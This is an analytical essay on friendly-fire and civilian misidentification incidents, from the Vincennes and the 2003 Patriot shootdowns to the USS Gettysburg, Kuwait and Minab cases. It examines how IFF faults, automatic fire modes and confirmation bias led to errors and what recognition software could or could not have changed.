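Of the three cases, the Vincennes offers the strongest support for relying on machines. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had worked very well, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its information. The crew's failure was the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A simple program could have compared the words "F-14, descending" with the recorded data and warned Rogers that they did not match. In 1994, software that passed the AWACS's IFF returns to the fighters could have shown the pilots that the helicopters were friendly.

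Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, a 1988 report on the leaked findings, is a little too simple in presenting the Vincennes case as a failure of the operators. The Aegis computers matched IFF replies to tracks correctly, but the supervisor's separate IFF set could display a reply from one aircraft while he had another selected. The inquiry recommended looking for a way to make the set follow the selected aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon also planned to change the displays and test operators psychologically. Another Aegis cruiser nonetheless shot down an American fighter in 2024.

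Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry, doubted that correct data would have saved flight 655. An operator had classified the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way even without the F-14 label, because it was flying straight at the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. The civilian code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and air routes. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft.

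Crist thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe had some reason to play down that mistake, because he had told the public that the aircraft was diving. But his argument about the rule still holds. A program written to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have fired at flight 655 even with accurate data. A program written to spare any aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code would have spared flight 655, but it would also have spared an attacker imitating an airliner. People would have to choose between those rules in advance, without knowing which kind of aircraft was coming.

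A program using the misaligned radar in Tehran would have received the same false indication of a threat. It could have caught the error by checking the track against scheduled departures, but only if its designers had programmed that check and given it the schedule. It would also have held fire if they had programmed it to wait for permission. But a weapon that has to wait for permission is not autonomous, and one reason to build autonomous weapons is that they can keep working when the link to a commander fails.

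The helicopter case is harder to judge. A machine would not have been competing with the F-16s, and it could have flown lower to look for longer. The lead pilot stayed high partly because he feared ground fire and hitting the ground, risks that an armed force might accept for an unmanned aircraft. But with only its own sensors, the machine would have received the same brief IFF reply followed by silence, and would have had to identify the same Hind-like outline.

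Giving every unit the same software is also risky. The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides reached different conclusions about the same aircraft, and a quick call between the ships might have exposed the mistake. Two ships running the same program on the same shared data would probably reach the same conclusion, even if it was wrong.

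## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Both times, the Patriot system had wrongly shown its crew an incoming enemy missile, whereas on the Vincennes the computers held the right data and the crew misread it.

### How Patriot sorts what it detects

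A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two operators sit at screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, which can also exchange information with the Air Force. The computer turns radar returns into tracks, each a running record of one object's position and movement.

The computer classifies each track as, for instance, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, it uses the track's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. A ballistic missile flies in a high arc, from which the computer can calculate where it was launched and where it will land. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, and it can look much like a fast aircraft descending towards the radar. Identification is a separate step. According to the US Army handbook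 chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, each track is identified as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the battery may attack a track once it counts as hostile.

In 2003 a target's label, as a missile or an aircraft, also determined what a crew was allowed to do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since Iraq had none in the air. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so a rule against firing at aircraft would not have helped unless they had first doubted the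 label.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode therefore makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the origins of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. He also complains that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

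When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army came out of the war confident.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the second aircraft began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired,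 and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

It is less certain why the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. A British missile unit that regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. There were procedures for returning with a failed IFF, but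 the crew could not follow them if they did not know about the failure.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Partly for this reason, it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, McCarthy (2013) points out that the battery was left with a single source of identification, which failed.

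The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to recognise a hostile missile, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the anti-radiation missile label. When the crew saw a missile symbol and then got no reply to their query, the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the symbol. But it had already helped to produce the symbol, so it was not independent evidence.

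Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than 10 seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact. These figures may cover different parts of the sequence. The British board thought that even a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

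US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News reported at the time. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Lambeth, who reported that several other crews had to manoeuvre hard and call AWACS aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. Counts of shootdowns do not include these near misses.

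After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they told batteries to put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. A battery could then do everything except launch a missile, and returning the launchers to ready would remove the last barrier to firing.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each unit's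 report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s, died.

Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, which meant his words amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired at the track.

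Hawley also says that no object matched the track. He attributes the false track to radar interference, which can occur between radars or within one. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18 nearby. Central Command's simpler account is that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but this does not explain how a jet could look like something so much faster.

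Better records might have settled this, but *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Robert Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had travelled with one of the battalion's batteries, and he relies partly on unnamed Army sources. He had seen false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

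The agreement between the Patriot units was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they shared tracks and may have been affected by the same interference. A report from an AWACS aircraft would have been stronger evidence than one from another Patriot.

According to Riggs's sources, an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, a third battery's screen then began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. This crew had more time, and despite orders to launch, the officers looked more closely at the flight data and held fire.

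The following day, the screen of the battery at the front showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the screen and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The crews could evidently overrule the computer when they had time or a recent reason to doubt it. But a crew that distrusts its screen may also ignore a real missile.

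### The two reviews

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a proper fix. It also found that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis could not reliably exchange data or work out which of their tracks belonged to the same object, so that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". It criticised Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation, and the training that taught operators to trust the system. The board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

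The Army's own study began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded its air defence centre, asked how crews could become vigilant at the right time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried that 2 of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units (18%) were friendly fire. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train.

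The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The designers assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested whether they could, and warnings about it did not reach training. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, crews learned a culture of reacting quickly, "engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

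Hawley had been warning about the automatic mode for years, so he was not a neutral observer. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and an investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about control and training, which makes it less likely that he found only what he expected.

Automation bias explains part of what happened, but better training could not have solved everything. A more sceptical crew in Kuwait would still have had no IFF response and no wider view of the airspace. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing as they had been taught. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the F/A-18 command centre because he had not aborted the missiles in flight, but Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

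### 18% or one in 20,500

The 18% figure is the share of engagements that were wrong (2 of 11), and it is very uncertain. If every engagement had the same independent chance of being wrong, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

The same two errors look few compared with the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot did not shoot down. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

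| Two shootdowns out of | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| 41,000 friendly sorties | 1 in 20,500 | about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

The sortie figure is only a crude false-positive rate, because many flights never came near a Patriot while others passed several. The board thought the 60 or so batteries in the region had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate per observation far lower. The intervals are also too narrow if the errors were connected, as these two were through their shared software and training.

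The two rates are consistent because the batteries had only nine Iraqi missiles to engage, so even one mistake per 20,500 sorties made almost a fifth of the engagements wrong. With the same nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, reducing that share to 1% would have required a rate of about one mistake per 450,000 sorties, which is 22 times lower.

A rough count puts mistaken attacks by American forces in 1991 at about 0.14%. Patriot's 18% is more than 100 times as high, but the troops of 1991 had tens of thousands of enemy targets to fire at. A pilot deciding whether to fly would care more about the rate per sortie. An operator deciding whether to fire at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The 18% comes closer to measuring that, though it leaves out the false tracks at which crews held fire.

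### The case for the automatic mode

Patriot's defenders can reply that it was set up for a worse missile threat than it faced. Intelligence briefings had warned of missiles with chemical warheads, and Riggs reports that one had predicted heavy attacks in the area where White died. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. Hawley agrees that a large salvo could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had engaged all of them while making the same two mistakes, only 1% of its engagements would have been wrong.

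Patriot also did its main job of defending against missiles. The board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful on the evidence of other sensors, and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that another six Iraqi missiles were not fired at because of where the system predicted they would land, so the software also helped avoid firing at harmless targets.

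Critics had reason to doubt a perfect record. After the 1991 war, the Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scud missiles, then lowered the figure to 24. The physicist Theodore Postol examined video of 28 attempts and found no destroyed warhead. He also noted that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were easier targets than Scuds. But he and other critics spoke in April 2003, before the board had reviewed the data, so the board's verdict is better evidence than their criticism.

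Patriot's success against missiles does not show that the automatic setting was right for the whole campaign. By the second shootdown, commanders knew that Patriot had already killed two friendly airmen, and that many friendly aircraft were flying but no Iraqi ones. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional study of Patriot's performance in 1991, said that the system should have been "stood down" after it shot down the Tornado. That would have left troops exposed to missiles Iraq could still fire. A less drastic option was to keep the automatic mode for confirmed salvos and require a check of the target's speed for a single track, though even that check takes seconds.

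### Changes after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, acted first. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. There were no more missiles to shoot at, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in place in 2017.

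In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army revised Patriot's software and tried out a larger battalion command post, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. It also added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

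In the operational test of the new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft still happened far too often, as did the dropped and mismatched tracks that can lead to them. Hawley's 2007 report says that the crews in the test were poorly prepared, so it is hard to separate the software's faults from those of the training. But real units also have undertrained crews. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

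Ten years later, Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for. Training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In 2018 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still listed better identification and fewer false tracks among the aims of Patriot's latest upgrade.

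## Aircraft lost to their own side in the Red Sea and the Iran war, 2024 to 2026

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggested two remedies: a more reliable IFF system, and a data link to tell every unit where the friendly aircraft were. By 2024 the US Navy had a newer encrypted IFF mode and a data link connecting its ships and fighters. But on 22 December of that year, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier for cruise missiles. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio project, reported that the ship had the latest version of Aegis. *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, from the defence news site TWZ, calls the Gettysburg the most advanced ship of its class in service. In 2026 the United States lost at least four more fighters to friendly fire during its war with Iran.

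### What the Gettysburg's crew knew

The Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen that was firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser commanded the air defence of the whole strike group (the carrier and its escorts), but it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy had cut ten planned days of joint training at sea to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the Truman launched on the evening of 21 December. Members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return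 or how the Houthis might respond.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. A US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had raised concerns with his superiors, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

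By the time the aircraft came back to land, almost everything that could have identified them was impaired.

| Source of information | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| The ship's IFF | Intermittent faults, unknown to the people on watch |
| Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | Unreliable for weeks, and out for about three hours earlier that night |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
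| Radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| Knowledge of the flight plan | Poor; observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed |

During the deployment, the IFF sometimes displayed out-of-date replies. At other times it did not display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode, or did not match replies to the tracks that the ships shared over their radar network. The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw the jets as unknown contacts on their screens and mistook them for cruise missiles.

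### Two missiles and no ceasefire

Early on 22 December local time (11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December), the two-man crew of the first F/A-18 was approaching the carrier when they saw a missile rise from the Gettysburg. They thought it was chasing a drone, but it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit the jet. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, which had recently refuelled from the first. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

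People elsewhere in the strike group quickly realised that something was wrong. At 11:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, and the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but by the time the order came, it could have protected only the third jet and any others still in the air.

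If the strike group engaged each of the four threats it shot down only once, two of its six engagements that night, or a third, were wrong. But that night is known only because it went badly. Investigators counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023. If the Navy made one correct engagement per attempt, the two wrong ones would be about 1% of all engagements. This figure is also crude, since an attempt could involve several missiles or none that the Navy fired at.

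The rapid change in the base rate is more important. During the Houthi attack, many of the objects approaching the ships were weapons. A few hours later, most approaching objects were probably American aircraft coming home. But the crew may have been tired and quicker to call an aircraft hostile after an attack, as air-defence crews were in Army exercises.

Business Insider reports that a German warship in the same campaign also fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024. Only a technical fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it.

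### The captain and the software

The investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025, blamed Hodges. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quoted its finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The investigators thought he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. But they also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited him, and they listed the IFF and Link 16 faults among the circumstances.

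The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), leaves out those faults. It mentions too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. That may be narrowly true, because Navy officials told reporters that at least part of the IFF problem was in the software.

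They also said the problem was "not just a cruiser issue". It existed across the fleet, and more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. After the shootdown, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

It is hard to know why only the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. Crews on other ships may have noticed the fault and worked around it, which would be a good argument for keeping people involved. Or the fault may never have coincided on those ships with aircraft returning from a strike, a change of watch and a poor data link. The Navy has not published how often other ships had the problem.

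The public version of the report also blacks out names and punishments. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the report does not say whether the Navy dismissed him for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group.

According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary separate from the investigation, the Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and blocks the launch if it receives a friendly reply. This safeguard should have worked even if everyone on the ship was confused. If the commentary is right, the system did not register a valid reply from either jet. The safeguard works only when a reply gets through. If the ship's IFF set fails, the ship can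 still fire at any aircraft, because otherwise it could not defend itself.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The next losses came on the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Central Command gave no cause and said it was investigating. In September, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the Congressional Research Service listed all three as lost to friendly fire.

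Press reports soon pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter, although "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. Another official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command would not comment.

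Video of one of the jets fits this account. The F-15E flies straight and level until a fairly small explosion hits it. A radar-guided missile would normally have set off a cockpit warning, and the crew would have tried to dodge. The F-15E has no sensor to warn of heat-seeking missiles, which also carry smaller warheads. The video is therefore some evidence for a heat-seeking missile from another aircraft, but it cannot show that one pilot fired all three missiles.

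Iranian state television broadcast a third account on 17 June. Three men with obscured faces said they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated. The interview does little to corroborate it, because the report had been public for three months and the pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit. They also dated their raid to the second day of the war, which may place it many hours before the F-15Es went down on the morning of 2 March, Kuwait time, unless they were counting the days loosely.

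Iranian aircraft were a real threat, however. In the same week, a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack an air base, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*.

If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, at least two checks should have come first. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and when the IFF result is unclear, Western air forces normally require a pilot to look at the target before shooting. The F-15Es went down after sunrise, at about 7 a.m. local time. Nobody has explained publicly whether the IFF failed, whether the codes were wrong, or whether the pilot looked and misidentified the aircraft.

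### The F-16 and "incorrect targeting"

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, after several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. Two days later Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot was in good condition.

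Central Command has not said what kind of aircraft was responsible. Iran's armed forces said it was another F-16, but an Iranian news agency gave a different account. *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) reports that an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. But *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The other crew may have misidentified the F-16, or they may have fired at a drone and had the missile home in on the wrong aircraft. Better target recognition would help much more in the first case than in the second.

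The Pentagon also announced that it was replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The reason given, in a statement quoted in *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* (Cunningham, 2026), was that there is nothing "friendly" about it. That's fair, but the new term is less precise. It could also describe a strike on a civilian house, and it fits poorly when a crew aims at the right target and the weapon malfunctions, as happened in 1991. If the Pentagon also starts to sort its records this way, they will be harder to compare with those of earlier wars.

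Slayton describes the loss of five fighters in the Iran war, four of them to friendly fire. Iran shot down the fifth, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that its pilot had ejected over Kuwait a month earlier. Friendly fire's share of the losses is so high partly because Iran shot down so few fighters. All nine people aboard the five aircraft lost to friendly fire between 2024 and 2026 survived, so a count of deaths would omit these incidents.

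### What better recognition software would have changed

Recognition software might have helped most over Kuwait. If a pilot fired heat-seeking missiles in daylight, the F-15Es were probably close enough for a camera to capture their shape, and software could have warned him that they looked like American aircraft. Distinguishing them from Iran's F-14s would not be trivial, since those also have two engines and two tail fins. If the software misidentified one F-15E, it might well misidentify all three, because they were the same type of aircraft.

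A machine would arguably have done better than the crew of the Gettysburg. The investigators thought that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. A program could have kept a list of the aircraft that had not yet landed, and the list would not have been lost when the watch changed. It might also have distinguished a jet slowing down to land from a cruise missile by the way it flew.

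But much of the Gettysburg's data was missing or wrong before anyone interpreted it, unlike the Vincennes's data in 1988. The Gettysburg had reduced radar coverage, so it may have had little flight history from which to recognise a jet. A list of aircraft still in the air would have depended on messages from the carrier and on a data link that kept failing. The software that handled IFF replies was also faulty.

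An unnoticed IFF fault can make a program greatly overestimate the chance that an approaching object is a missile. Suppose ten friendly jets and two enemy missiles are approaching, and a working IFF set gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft. On average, half a jet and two missiles will not reply, so about 80% of the silent objects are missiles. If the IFF set has failed, all 12 objects are silent and only 17% of them are missiles, but a program that assumes the set is working will still calculate 80%.

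The crew of the Gettysburg seem to have made a similar mistake. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The most useful software that night might therefore have been a program that monitored the ship's own equipment. If several aircraft known to be friendly stop replying at once, the fault is probably in the ship's IFF set, and a computer can check for this continuously.

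A crew that knew its IFF was broken would still need a rule for whether to fire on objects it couldn't identify. Holding fire would have let the two F/A-18s land safely, but a few hours earlier it could have let a Houthi cruise missile through.

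## Civilians taken for enemies in Kabul in 2021 and Minab in 2026

The Gettysburg's crew had only minutes to identify what was approaching the ship, but misidentification can also happen when there is much more time to check. The Americans who ordered a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had watched their target for about eight hours, and the strike killed ten civilians. The analysts responsible for a building in the Iranian town of Minab had years to notice that it had become a school. The attack on the school on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

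### Eight hours in Kabul

In late August 2021 the United States was evacuating people from Kabul, and an Islamic State suicide bomber had just killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the airport. A strike cell in Qatar (a team that finds targets and organises attacks on them) was responsible for stopping the next attack. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the cell wrongly identified an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, as a potential threat and followed his car around the city. The Americans thought the containers he had loaded into the car were explosives, but reporters established within two weeks that they held water. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest was two, according to names and ages published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

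Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. His full report is classified, but Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his finding of "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". His team questioned 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. He concluded that they had "truly believed" they were attacking an imminent threat.

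Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Suppose a team starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a driver is a bomber. Seeing him load his car should change those odds only if bombers load cars more often than aid workers do. If both are equally likely to do it, the odds should stay at 1 to 100, even after eight hours of such observations. But if the team treats every stop, passenger and package as twice as likely to come from a bomber, seven of them raise the odds to 128 to 100, and the driver now seems more likely than not to be a bomber. Anyone running errands by car could make seven such stops or pickups in a morning. Longer surveillance can therefore make a mistaken team more certain, unless someone is assigned to ask what an innocent man's day would look like.

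Said described the mistake in Kabul as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that surveillance video showed a child at the compound two minutes before the strike. Said thought the analysts could easily have missed the child, because they had only hours to absorb what he had weeks to study.

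Software that detects people in video might have detected the child, and a warning might have stopped the launch. But the software would not have shown that Ahmadi was harmless. The team followed the car it meant to follow and was wrong about Ahmadi's intentions, which do not show up in an image.

Said called the strike "very unique" and advised against drawing conclusions from it about other drone strikes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The threat and the time pressure were unusual, but confirmation bias can also occur outside an evacuation. The Intercept (2021) adds that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin".

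### How the school stayed on the target list

The building in Minab had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Its conversion to civilian use was visible in satellite images, which journalists later used to reconstruct the change, but the United States had not updated its target record.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall cuts the building off from the base, and new entrances open | Military target |
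| By 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | Military target |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool; the target database still lists a military target |
| 2022 | More walls separate a neighbouring clinic | Military target |
| 28 February 2026 | Pupils are in class | Military target |

The account of the 2019 note comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the Pentagon's inquiry. The analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw it. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

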